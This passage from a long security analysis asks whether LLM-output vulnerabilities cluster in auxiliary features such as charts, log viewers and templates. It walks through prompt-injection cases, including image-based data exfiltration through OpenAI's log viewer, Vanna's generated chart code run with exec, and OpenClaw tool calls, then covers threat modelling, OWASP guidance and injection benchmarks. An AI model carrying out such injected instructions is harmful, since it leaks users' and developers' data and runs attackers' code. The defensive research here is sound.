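A developer could also remove images from answers, block outside image sources or display everything as plain text, but these defences in the application did not change how OpenAI's website displayed the stored answer. PromptArmor points out that a cleaned answer can look odd or empty, which may prompt the user to click "thumbs down" and so send the conversation for review. An attack that failed against the user could therefore still work against the developer, whose logs might cover many customers.

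PromptArmor also found unsafe image display in several of OpenAI's preview screens, where developers test assistants and agents before release. It reported the problem on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd closed the report as not applicable on 4 December, after four rounds of follow-up and before OpenAI had seen it. OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability after PromptArmor published its article. On 22 January 2026, the last date in PromptArmor's timeline, OpenAI reopened the report and indicated that a fix was under way.

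A log viewer needs formatting less than a chat window does. Someone investigating a suspicious answer needs to see exactly what the model wrote, including the full address of any image. Plain text shows that address without contacting the image's server, whereas a rendered image hides the address.

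## Does the risk really cluster in auxiliary features?

A list of serious flaws in charts, previews and logs can't show that risk clusters there, however long it gets. Someone could compile an equally alarming list of flaws in database queries or agents' shell commands. The case for clustering rests instead on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Auxiliary features often pass model output to powerful sinks, such as a code interpreter.
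2. They run with the privileges of the program around them.
3. Developers and security researchers examine them less closely than headline features.
4. Therefore, serious flaws concentrate in auxiliary features.

The conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true, because it is a comparison between auxiliary and headline features. If headline features reach equally powerful sinks with the same privileges, only the third premise distinguishes auxiliary features from them.

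"Concentrate" is also ambiguous. It could mean that auxiliary features account for most of the serious flaws, or that an auxiliary feature is more likely than a headline feature to have one. A product usually has a few headline features and many auxiliary ones, so the auxiliary features could account for most of the flaws even if each one were fairly safe.

### Sinks and privileges

In its warning about `exec` and `eval`, NVIDIA's red team remarks that developers may use these functions to generate plots, and sometimes extend them to calculations, SQL queries and data analysis. This suggests that charts are a common reason for developers to add `exec` to an application, and that its use can then spread to the product's main work. But the red team makes this remark in passing and gives no figures to support it.

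Headline features often have powerful sinks too, by design. A tool that answers questions from a database has to run queries, and a programming agent has to run commands. But some auxiliary features have weak sinks. The flaw in Auto-GPT's console, for example, only let an attacker display misleading text.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that the form of a model's output partly determines the threat. If a model describes a command in prose, no part of the program can run it, but the same command in a tool call may run immediately. Auxiliary features range from plain-text logs to Python interpreters, so the first premise is true of many of them, but it doesn't distinguish them from headline features.

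The second premise has better support as a comparison, at least in Vanna. The SQL queries behind its main feature had only the permissions of the database account, a limit that database makers had already built. Its chart code had no similar limit and ran with the permissions of the whole host program.

This contrast doesn't hold everywhere. PandasAI and PlotAI ran generated code inside the host program as their main feature. A script in an answer shown on an ordinary web page doesn't get the server's privileges, because the reader's browser confines it to that site. The second premise mainly applies to features that run code on a server and to desktop chat programs that give their pages too much access.

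### Less scrutiny, and fewer reports

Two of the earlier cases support the third premise. Vanna's built-in web app had a step for checking SQL but none for chart code, and Cyata found plenty of research on LangChain's tools but little on its core library. PandasAI is a partial counterexample because its main feature still had serious flaws after its developers and outside researchers had worked on it for many months.

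Automated tools probably don't explain much of any difference in scrutiny between headline and auxiliary features. CodeQL and Semgrep are established tools that trace untrusted data through source code. According to Xu and colleagues, they treat a model's reply as opaque and never as a source of untrusted data, so they stop tracing at that point in both kinds of feature. If auxiliary features get less scrutiny, the more likely reason is where human reviewers, testers and bounty hunters choose to look.

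Low scrutiny also makes the argument hard to test. It leaves more flaws in the code, but people find and report fewer of them, so a neglected feature could have many flaws and no CVE records. Someone who believes in clustering can treat a high count of auxiliary flaws as confirmation and explain away a low count by saying that nobody has looked. A fair test would require equal scrutiny of both kinds of feature, which vulnerability databases don't provide.

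### Forty-one flaws that needed a model

Ma and colleagues provide the most useful count, because they checked whether each flaw needed a language model. They searched three vulnerability databases for the 230 open-source components that the bug bounty platform Huntr listed as targets, matching names against the affected-product fields to avoid stray mentions. The searches returned 1,489, 550 and 1,751 records, which came to 2,888 separate vulnerabilities without duplicates.

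They judged 2,772 of these unrelated to language models. That is less surprising than it sounds, because Huntr's targets include general machine-learning and computing frameworks. Of the remaining 116, 75 were LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 41 were LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. The 41 divide as follows:

| How the model's output took effect | Flaws | Share of the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The application ran generated code or an expression | 20 | 49% |
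| The application ran a generated database query | 7 | 17% |
| An agent chose a tool or filled in its arguments | 7 | 17% |
| The application displayed the output unsafely | 4 | 10% |
| The application parsed or dispatched the output unsafely | 3 | 7% |

Flaws that need a model make up 1.4% of the whole collection but 35% of the 116 flaws that concern language-model systems. Ma and colleagues found that only 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities in an earlier dataset, LLMSCBench, needed a model. A team that worried only about model output would therefore miss most of the published flaws in the software it depends on.

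The 41 flaws are unusually severe, with 21 of them (51.2%) rated critical. This supports the view that passing model output to other programs is dangerous. It doesn't show that auxiliary features are more dangerous than headline ones, because the figure covers all five routes together. The choice of components may also have raised the figure, since Huntr pays for reports and bounty hunters have good reason to prefer severe flaws. The ratings are also uneven, with much the same mistake in Vanna scored 2.1 in one case and 9.8 in another.

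### Between 17% and 66%

Ma and colleagues did not record whether each vulnerable feature was auxiliary. Their categories do allow a rough range for the auxiliary share. The calculation is this reference's own, and it depends on three assumptions:

- The 14 flaws in database queries and agent actions were in headline features.
- The 7 flaws in display and parsing were in auxiliary features.
- The 20 flaws in generated code could have been in either, since the code might draw an optional chart or do the analysis that people chose the product for.

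The data don't show whether most of the 41 flaws are in auxiliary features. The auxiliary share is 7 of 41 (17%) if all 20 code flaws are in headline features, and 27 of 41 (66%) if all 20 are in auxiliary features. Auxiliary features account for a majority only if they contain at least 14 of the 20.

Reading the 20 records would narrow the range and take fairly little work. They probably include the LangChain component for maths questions and Langroid's calculation field. Both are auxiliary by the removal test, since each framework would still serve its purpose without them. If both are among the 20, the lower bound rises to 9 of 41, or 22%.

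These two examples also show a weakness in the removal test, which is that developers can do without almost any single part of a framework. One of Ma and colleagues' query flaws let SQL written by a model create files on the server. It was in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. A strict reader could call that SQL feature auxiliary too, and could probably say the same of many of the other 13 supposed headline flaws. The upper bound would then rise well above 66%. But if nearly every part of a framework counts as auxiliary, finding that its flaws are in auxiliary features is hardly informative.

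The lower bound is also uncertain. One of the display flaws was in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, and displaying messages is arguably its main job. Counting that flaw under headline features instead lowers the bound from 17% to 15%.

Even an exact share would show only how the flaws are divided between auxiliary and headline features. To find out whether auxiliary features are flawed more often, one also needs to know how many places in these products use model output, and how many of those are auxiliary. Suppose 27 of the 41 flaws were in auxiliary features. If auxiliary features made up 80% of the places that use model output, each auxiliary place would be about half as likely to have a flaw as a headline one. If they made up 40%, each would be almost three times as likely.

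Nobody seems to have published that denominator, but estimating it looks feasible. Xu and colleagues collected 8,119 pairs from Python applications on GitHub, each containing text inserted into a prompt and the model's output. They labelled how much of the inserted text survived in the output and whether the output was prose, structured data or something executable. They didn't label the feature's role, but researchers could do so for a sample of the pairs.

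### GitHub's advisories

Shifat and colleagues used keywords such as "gpt", "langchain" and "vllm" to find 295 GitHub security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 260 concerned packages that were built around language models or common in systems that use them. The researchers drew 100 of the 260 at random and classified them using the ten risk categories in OWASP's list for language-model applications.

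Supply chain risks, which involve compromised or vulnerable models, data, tools and dependencies, appeared in 44 advisories. Excessive agency, in which a system gives a model too much autonomy or permission, appeared in 20. Prompt injection appeared in 18, disclosure of sensitive information and uncontrolled use of resources in 17 each, and improper output handling in 12. The counts add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories have several labels.

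None of these categories corresponds to auxiliary features. Supply chain comes closest, since Shifat and colleagues conclude that exposure is concentrated more in dependencies, plugins and surrounding infrastructure than in the models. But a dependency can provide a product's main feature, and many of these flaws don't involve model output. The most common weakness in the group was operating-system command injection, followed by missing authentication.

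The OWASP counts can't substitute for a count of features, so they are not evidence for or against clustering. The 20 advisories labelled excessive agency can't all be treated as flaws in headline agents, or the 12 labelled improper output handling as flaws in previews and parsers, because 8 advisories have both labels. Only 4 have output handling but not excessive agency. The categories often describe successive stages of one attack. Seven advisories have both of those labels and prompt injection as well, because an attacker's text influenced the model, the application failed to check the result, and the component that received it had too much power. Vanna's charting flaw would fit all three descriptions.

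Shifat and colleagues also found no new kind of programming mistake specific to language models behind the vulnerabilities. Code injection was the most common, with 24 of the 295 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. These mistakes can occur wherever a program uses untrusted text, so there is little reason to expect them only in auxiliary features.

### What NVIDIA's testers found

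NVIDIA's red team has assessed dozens of applications, many of them before release, so its findings depend less on what outsiders choose to publish. Of its three most significant findings, only the display of active content mainly concerns auxiliary features. Running generated code without enough isolation affects both optional charts and products built to run code. Poor permissions on the documents a model can search may let users see material they shouldn't, or let outsiders add text that the model will read. This search is usually a main feature, since people choose a document assistant to find things in their documents. The list doesn't include a count for each finding, but it gives little reason for a tester to concentrate on auxiliary features and ignore the main capability.

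A longer list from the same company, in *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), is similarly mixed. It covers problems that the team had seen in deployed systems. Plugins (add-on tools that a model can use) ran text through `eval`, passed unsafe queries to databases or made web requests they shouldn't have. Applications also failed to escape HTML, leaked session data through Markdown and stored logs insecurely. Harang notes that retrieval applications are over-represented because they are among the most common that the team sees. The flaws in any such list presumably also reflect which systems its compilers see most often. Because both accounts come from one team, they are best treated as one piece of evidence.

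### Headline agents fail too

OpenClaw, an agent that people can talk to through messaging apps, is the strongest counterexample, because running commands for users is a large part of its appeal. Xu and colleagues cite 512 reported vulnerabilities in it, eight of them critical. In one, CVE-2026-22175, text in an attacker's message enters the prompt, the model may turn it into a tool call, and OpenClaw then runs the call as a command. The data flow is much the same as in Vanna's charts, but it goes through the product's main capability.

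*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 advisories by the part of the system they affect. The recurring design flaws include parsing failures in the engine that applies policy to commands, a safeguard very close to the headline feature. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) maps OpenClaw's reported problems to MITRE's catalogue and counts 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. The three totals use different units, so they shouldn't be added together.

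These numbers are far larger than the 41 in Ma and colleagues' dataset, which covers 2023 to 2025. If even a tenth of the 470 advisories needed a model, this one agent would have more LLM-in-the-loop flaws than all 230 components in that dataset together. A combined count could then make headline features look far worse than auxiliary ones.

That result would be misleading too. Many of OpenClaw's flaws are probably ordinary ones that don't need a model, and a popular agent attracts far more researchers than a small charting library. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* also finds that the weaknesses arise where parts of the agent interact rather than within isolated components. Some of those flaws may not clearly belong to either kind of feature. Still, the 470 advisories make it hard to argue that intense public attention keeps a headline feature free of flaws.

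### Which flaws get published

Researchers tend to write about cases that surprise them, as the flaw in Vanna's charts surprised JFrog. A report that a database assistant can be prompted to run a harmful query might seem too obvious to publish. Some developers may not consider code execution a flaw in a product whose purpose is to run code. Both tendencies would make auxiliary features look riskier than they are.

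Closed products are largely missing from the two datasets. Ma and colleagues included only open-source components, and Shifat and colleagues left out vendors' own advisories. This could bias the result in either direction. The best-known flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the one in DeepSeek's chat website, involved the display of answers, so adding closed products might raise the auxiliary share. But outsiders can examine a closed product's display much more easily than the code on its servers, so its headline feature may have equally serious flaws that only the company could find.

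Neither dataset accounts for how many people use the vulnerable feature. A flaw in PlotAI counts as much as one in LangChain, and a chart that is on by default counts as much as one that developers must install separately. For someone deciding what to fix first, the number of users may matter more than the proportion of flaws in each kind of feature. A rare flaw in a feature that runs for every user could endanger more people than several flaws in options that hardly anyone has enabled.

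### Log4Shell

Convenience features caused serious vulnerabilities long before applications ran model output. The best-known example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, free software that Java programs use to keep logs. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the flaw to July 2013, when a member of the open-source community submitted code for a feature that let Log4j look up information through a Java directory service. The feature was meant to make data easier to store and retrieve, and Log4j's volunteer maintainers reviewed and accepted it.

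As a result, an attacker who got a particular kind of text into a log message could make Log4j fetch code from another server and run it. This was not difficult, because log messages often include text from outsiders. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021, more than eight years after the feature was added. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from it.

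All three premises apply to Log4j's lookup feature. It had a powerful sink, it ran with the privileges of the program doing the logging, and nobody with the right expertise had examined it closely enough. It was auxiliary at two levels, because it was a convenience inside Log4j and logging was itself a convenience in most of the thousands of programs that included Log4j.

Log4Shell shows how bad a flaw in an auxiliary feature can be, but not how often such flaws occur. People remember it because it was a disaster, and nobody keeps a list of the harmless convenience features that open-source projects accepted in 2013.

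The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone with enough experience could have found the problem in Log4j, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught it. This makes the third premise more plausible, but the explanation is partly a lack of money, and a project that can't afford an expert review of its auxiliary features may not be able to afford one of its main functions either.

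### Drivers in the Linux kernel

Researchers have made an even-handed comparison for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, of the kind that is missing for language-model applications. In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues used automatic checkers to look for 12 types of programming error in 21 versions of the kernel. They preferred this to manual error reports, which tend to over-represent the code that skilled developers happened to inspect.

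Device drivers, the pieces of code that operate particular hardware, had by far the most errors. That alone meant little, because drivers made up over 70% of the code in the latest version. Chou and colleagues therefore divided the number of errors by the number of places where a programmer could have made that error:

error rate = errors found ÷ opportunities for the error

Chou and colleagues then compared the error rate in drivers with the rate in the rest of the kernel. The rate in drivers was almost three times as high for four of the checkers, and almost seven times as high for errors in handling locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. They suggested two reasons for the difference. Driver developers often know the device better than the operating system, and drivers get less testing than code that everyone runs because few sites have any particular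 device.

Both explanations also fit auxiliary features fairly well. Someone adding a chart may know the charting library better than the security of the application around it, and may test only whether the chart looks right. The sevenfold figure deserves some caution because it applies to one type of error, of which Chou and colleagues found only 26 examples.

Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2011) repeated the work with new checkers in *Faults in Linux*, which covered versions released between late 2003 and early 2010. Drivers still had the most faults in total, but their fault rate had fallen below the rates for processor-specific code and file system code. The team's longer study, *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014), found that the rate in drivers had been about average since version 2.6.19.

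The two teams' findings don't really contradict each other. Palix and colleagues first ran their checkers on the last version in the 2001 study and found a broadly similar pattern, including a rate of lock faults more than eight times as high in drivers as in the other code. The difference appeared in later versions, and they attribute the improvement partly to the attention that drivers had received, to which the 2001 study contributed.

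Drivers are an imperfect analogy for charts and previews. A network driver is essential to someone who needs the network, and most of the faults in these studies were not known to be security holes. Still, the studies show that a type of code can have an unusually high fault rate that returns to normal within a few years. If auxiliary features are riskier because people neglect them, their risk could also fall once developers check chart code as carefully as they check SQL.

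Neglect may then cause faults elsewhere. In the later Linux versions, the code for particular processors usually had the highest fault rate, and over 90% of its faults were outside the directories for x86, the type of processor in most personal computers. This is partly because there was so much code for other processors, since Linux supported two dozen processor families by 2011. The pattern would also be consistent with faults surviving longest in code that few people run. A security team could apply the same idea to a language-model product by checking the least-tested code paths first, whether or not they belong to an auxiliary feature.

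## Why threat models miss these features

A team can check its least-tested code paths first only if it knows which paths exist. Teams often work this out through threat modelling, a structured attempt to identify what could go wrong with a system, ideally before anyone uses it. A threat model usually has four parts:

- Assets are the things worth protecting. The sales assistant's include the sales figures, the database password, the key for the model service and the managers' login sessions.
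- Entry points are the places where outsiders' data gets in, such as the question box and the notes field on the order form.
- A data-flow diagram has shapes for people, programs and data stores, and arrows for the data that moves between them.
- Trust boundaries are lines across the diagram. Wherever an arrow crosses one, the team asks what would happen if the data were hostile.

The diagram therefore determines which questions the team asks. The team can miss a dangerous sink if they leave out the arrow leading to it, or if they draw the arrow but no boundary crosses it.

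### Seven consumers of model output

Suppose the company has extended the sales assistant since its launch. The model can now call a tool to email a chart to a colleague, so the program needs a parser for tool calls. Managers can ask for a monthly report, and the model writes its layout as a Jinja2 template. The log is now an event log, which the program reads to restore conversations. Developers have a trace viewer, a web page that displays each step of past runs.

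The model's text now has seven consumers:

| Consumer | Sink | What the sink can reach | Does the user see the output first? | On a diagram of the headline feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | Database engine | Whatever the assistant's database account can read or change | No, the query runs immediately | Yes |
| Chart code | `exec` | Everything the host program can reach, including passwords and keys | No | No |
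| Answer display | The manager's browser | The manager's session on the site, and outside servers through image requests | No, the manager first sees the answer when the browser displays it | Only as an arrow back to the manager |
| Tool-call parser | The code that converts the tool's arguments | Everything the host program can reach, if the parser evaluates the arguments | No | No |
| Report template | Template engine | Possibly everything the host program can reach, unless the engine restricts templates | No, the manager sees only the finished report | No |
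| Event log | The code that rebuilds objects from the log | Possibly the host program's secrets, depending on which objects the code will rebuild | Partly: the manager sees the answer but not the other fields in the model's response | No |
| Trace viewer | A developer's browser | The developer's session, which may cover every manager's conversations | Not always, since the log may include answers that a filter blocked | No |

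A diagram of the headline feature would show the manager, the assistant, the model and the database, and omit five of the seven consumers. It would probably include the answer display, but as the end of the process and not as a place where text can take effect.

The manager doesn't see the SQL query before it runs either. The database account's permissions can limit what the query does, but that limit may be missing. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe research on a chatbot whose database account could access every table and run any type of statement, although the chatbot's users were outsiders with no direct database access. Adding a sink to the diagram helps only if the team then checks its permissions.

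The report template has a precedent, although it may look like the least realistic entry. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe an application in which one component passed the model's reply straight to Jinja2 as the template, which let an attacker run commands on the server.

The paper's generic diagram of a web application with a language model would be a better starting point than a diagram of the headline feature. It places the model between the user's interface and the services behind it, including databases, template engines, file-processing components, external tools and stores for an agent's memory. A team using it would probably find the report template and the email tool. The team could still miss the chart code, because the paper excludes generated program code, and the trace viewer, because the interface in the diagram is the user's.

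The memory store shows why a threat model should include arrows out of storage as well as into it. In a scenario that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed, an attacker makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that plants false text in an agent's memory. Nothing harmful happens until the model retrieves the text, perhaps much later. Data also flows both into and out of the event log, but a team that thinks of logs as records may draw only the arrow going in.

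### Why arrows are missing

A threat-modelling session tends to start from a product description, which names the headline feature. A description of the sales assistant would probably mention questions and database queries, and perhaps charts as the output the manager receives. This explanation is mostly inferred. In the best documented example, which concerns attackers rather than developers, JFrog's researchers expected to find Vanna's flaw in its SQL.

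A default setting can add a consumer of model output without anyone deciding to have one. Vanna's documented default was to have charting on, though the effect of this on threat models is an inference. If developers had needed to switch charts on, they might have discussed the decision during design, and someone might have added an arrow to the threat model's diagram.

The sink may also be inside a library that the team imported. Such sinks are well documented. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite LLMSmith, a research project that traced paths from users' input through a model to functions that run code, and found 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks. Teams probably overlook these sinks because they draw a library as a single box, or don't draw it at all. This is an inference, but it seems fairly safe, since few teams have time to read the source code of a framework, let alone of the other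 packages it installs.

Waiting for someone else to find the problem may take years. Shifat and colleagues cite a study of 1,396 vulnerability reports on Python packages, which found that flaws often took more than three years to surface and that more than half had no fix when they became public. People reading the code can also miss flaws, as auditors did with LangChain's missing escape.

### Why no boundary crosses the arrow

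A team may include the chart step in its diagram and still treat the code as safe, because the model looks like one of the application's own components. This explanation has the most support in the literature. MITRE's catalogue entry on unvalidated model output, as reproduced in CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1426*, suggests that developers may overestimate how well input filtering and model alignment (training a model to behave as intended) work, and so rely on them heavily. A team that believes its model will write only chart code has little reason to put a boundary after it.

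Security research may have encouraged this way of drawing the system. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compared earlier surveys. Those on web security generally assumed predictable processing and clear trust boundaries, while those on language models often treated the model as the attacker's final target rather than a route to something else. A team that learned from the web security surveys would have no obvious place for the model on its diagram, and one that learned from the language model surveys might not draw any arrows leading out of the model.

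Both sources give expert opinion about how developers and researchers think. Neither examined product teams' threat models, so how often teams make this mistake is unknown.

Published advisories do little to correct this, since Shifat and colleagues found that GitHub's have no field for a model's involvement. The link between this gap and worse threat models is only an inference, and it is probably the weakest explanation here, because a team can draw a good diagram without consulting any advisories.

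### OWASP's advice on model output

*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the entry on unchecked model output in OWASP's list of ten risks, advises developers to treat the model "as any other user", with no trust by default. In the sales assistant, this would put a boundary around the model, and every arrow leaving it would cross that boundary.

The entry's examples cover some of the seven consumers better than others. The chart code, answer display and database query are easy to recognise because the examples include `exec` and `eval`, the browser and SQL queries. The examples also include file paths and email templates, but the email example is about unsafe text inside a template, which is a different problem from a model writing the template itself. None of the examples covers parsers.

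The entry mentions logging only as a safeguard that helps developers notice attacks. The advice is good, but a team that follows it will build a log and probably a page for viewing it, and both are new components that handle model output. The entry also recommends encoding output that goes back to users. Those users arguably include a developer reading a trace, but a hurried team might not read the advice that way.

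OWASP recommends parameterised queries for SQL, but this advice doesn't fit the sales assistant well because the model writes the whole query and could write a harmful one that is correctly parameterised. The database account's permissions matter more than parameterisation.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the risk to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. One example is a tool that only needs to read a database but connects with an account that can also change and delete records. Another is a plugin that developers tried and replaced but left available to the model, much as Vanna 2.0 kept its old charting code.

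The entry also warns against open-ended functions. If an application only has to write a file, OWASP prefers a function that only writes files to one that can run any shell command. By the same reasoning, a team would replace generated chart code with a fixed charting function. But the entry is about "extensions" that a model can call, and the sales assistant's chart step runs in a fixed order without the model calling anything. A team could read the entry carefully and conclude that it didn't apply to charts.

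### What changed in OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the web security company Invicti, improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth place, but its scope grew to include terminals and programming tools that interpret control sequences, as Auto-GPT's console did. The entry also now covers displays that automatically fetch outside material mentioned in the model's output, so a team reading it has a better chance of recognising the trace viewer as a sink.

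Invicti attributes the lower rank of output handling to other risks becoming more urgent, so the fall doesn't mean that OWASP considers the problem solved. Even so, a team with time for only the first five entries would miss output handling in the 2026 list, though it was among those five in 2025.

OWASP's ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to incident data. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, but only 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The data help check the practitioners' opinions, but they don't cover unreported risks. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP kept it first and attributes the low count to teams' efforts to defend against it.

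Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place. This may help auxiliary features indirectly, because the advice increasingly concerns what a manipulated model can affect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP tells developers to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what its output can reach. To follow that advice, a team has to list where the output goes.

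OWASP has had a separate list for agentic applications since December 2025. Invicti explains that the older list covers a model used as a component, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, calling tools and keeping memory between sessions. The original sales assistant belonged under the older list. Once the model can decide to email a chart, the agentic list applies too. The charts, templates and trace viewer still use the model as a component, so a team that now calls its product an agent and reads only the agentic list could overlook them. OWASP warns that neither list is complete on its own.

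### CWE-1426 and the German catalogue

CWE-1426, MITRE's class for unvalidated model output, seems to describe the whole problem, and all seven consumers could have this weakness.

However, MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages analysts from assigning the class to real vulnerabilities, and GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three that have it, including one in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. A team can still use CWE-1426 as a reminder to ask about each arrow that leaves the model, but searching for it will turn up almost none of the past cases that would show where to look.

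A team could know that remote code execution was possible and still not realise that its chart feature ran code. General warnings were available early. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security first published its catalogue of generative AI risks in May 2023. The edition of 4 April 2024, published eight weeks before the first Vanna record appeared, listed remote code execution attacks as a separate risk and included a table matching countermeasures to risks.

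The 2025 edition, by Alt and colleagues, is more specific about applications. It recommends setting clear trust boundaries between the model, the application, outside resources and added functions, and testing the whole system, including all interfaces. It also advises checking how modules such as a code interpreter might affect one another. Like OWASP, it presents logging as a safeguard.

The catalogue assigns each countermeasure to developers, operators or users. Operators and users are meant to limit an application's rights, operators and developers to validate output, and users alone to review code before passing it to a shell or a browser. That last piece of advice makes sense when someone copies code out of a chat window, but users can't follow it when an application silently runs the code that draws a chart.

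### Who is responsible for an unsafe default

PandasAI's warnings about generated code and Vanna's hardening guide imply that running code is documented behaviour, and that whoever deploys the library has to isolate it. LangChain, by contrast, treated an unsafe default as a flaw even when it is documented, and changed its defaults at the risk of breaking existing applications.

One reason to leave isolation to the deployer rather than the maintainer is that only the deployer knows who can submit text, what the host program can reach and which sandbox the company already uses. Some of OWASP's advice on excessive agency also covers things only a deployer can set up, such as database account permissions.

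Python's manual includes a warning about `exec`, but it would be odd to call the function itself a vulnerability. A library whose purpose is to run generated code could reasonably be treated the same way. If its intended behaviour counted as a vulnerability, the library would have a permanent entry in the vulnerability catalogue, and people might start to ignore such entries. A compulsory sandbox would also burden people who face little risk.

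Unsafe defaults are a problem because documentation protects only people who know they need it. Someone who installs a database assistant has no particular reason to look for advice on isolating Python. Many deployers won't find and fix the problem themselves, but a maintainer can fix it once for everyone who upgrades. With a safe default, developers who want generated charts can still switch them on, and in doing so they learn that the feature exists.

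This side can also cite OWASP, since a function that the application doesn't need is excessive even if it is documented. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure output handling* similarly places the fault in an application that trusts a model's output too much and passes it directly to other systems. That doesn't quite settle where the fault lies, because the code that trusts the output may be in the library or in what the deployer built around it.

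Vanna, PlotAI and PandasAI all have vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. A CVE number establishes that an attack is possible, but not who should have prevented it.

The argument that a behaviour was documented is strongest when the deployer knowingly chose it. It holds fairly well for PandasAI, which is open about running generated Python, though an optional sandbox was still worth including. It is weak for Vanna's charts, which were optional but on by default. The hardening guide also came too late for anyone who had deployed Vanna before JFrog's report.

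The maintainer of an auxiliary feature should be responsible for a safe default, and a deployer who switches on something riskier should be responsible for isolating it. The company behind the sales assistant has both roles, because it deploys other people's libraries and chooses the defaults for its own managers.

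## How evaluations could cover every place model output goes

Once a team has listed everything that consumes its model's output, it still has to find out which of those consumers are safe. An attack on the sales assistant's charts succeeds only if the model writes hostile code and the application lets that code do harm. The chance of success is therefore a product:

chance of a successful attack = chance that the model produces harmful output × chance that the application lets it take effect

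Most published evaluations measure how often a model produces harmful output. Fewer measure what an application then does with that output, which also determines whether an attack succeeds. For example, if an injection makes the model write hostile chart code 2% of the time, 2% of attacks succeed when the application runs whatever code it receives, but none succeed when it draws charts from a fixed list and never runs generated code.

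### What current tests measure

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a test environment for agents that call tools, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the tasks as involving office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Each injection is placed where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and the agent is given an ordinary request. Fixed functions then inspect the environment for signs that, for example, the agent sent an email or transferred money.

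This is a good way to judge an attack because it checks the effect and doesn't rely on another model's rating of the reply. The benchmark also runs each of the attacker's goals as a normal user request. Without that comparison, an agent that couldn't transfer money at all would look secure. But the benchmark uses its own tools, so a company can learn how its chosen model behaves when calling tools and still not know whether its own parser runs the arguments as code.

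*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) includes 500 prompts that request misuse of a code interpreter, with 100 in each of five categories, including escaping from a container and leaking sensitive information. The tested model replies to each prompt, and a second model judges whether the reply complies or refuses, without using an interpreter. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) therefore treats this part of the suite as a test of refusal. Two products built on the same model would get the same result even if one ran generated code in an empty container and the other ran it on a server that stored passwords.

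*CIBER* (2026) comes closer to testing the application, because it compares agent designs as well as models. One agent, OpenCodeInterpreter, scans code for forbidden syntax, runs it in a sandbox and cleans the output. The other, Open Interpreter, runs code on the user's own computer. The benchmark uses risk scenarios from an earlier dataset and four attack methods, including poisoned memory. It still covers only one type of sink, code execution, which is the main feature of both agents.

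The open-source scanner garak can test a whole dialogue system, so a team could run it on the sales assistant itself. *garak* (2024) compares it to Nmap, which finds machines on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. Garak's probes similarly send prompts, and its detectors analyse the replies. According to NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, the scanner covers more than 120 vulnerability categories.

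A detector that scans only the reply would miss attacks whose effects appear elsewhere or later. For example, hostile chart code could copy a password to another server and then draw a normal chart. An injection could also take effect a month later, when a developer opens the trace viewer.

NVIDIA warns that a perfect score on any fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a model is secure, because its developer can patch it against the public prompts or use them in training. A low score on such a security benchmark does still indicate weaknesses.

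### Prompt-injection scores in system cards

AI companies now publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. These results have improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection in the company's own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored near the maximum on them.

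The same card includes a harder test from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The test used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and tool use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Repetition alone can't easily explain the gap between OpenAI's 0.21% failure rate and Gray Swan's 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time:

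1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 0.031

Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder for Astra too. They came from outside OpenAI, which had trained Astra against an automated attacker and based its internal tests on the same approach.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for injection in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios, and the model's Gray Swan figure after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. These numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking Opus 5 against Astra, since the two companies may have used different versions of the benchmark.

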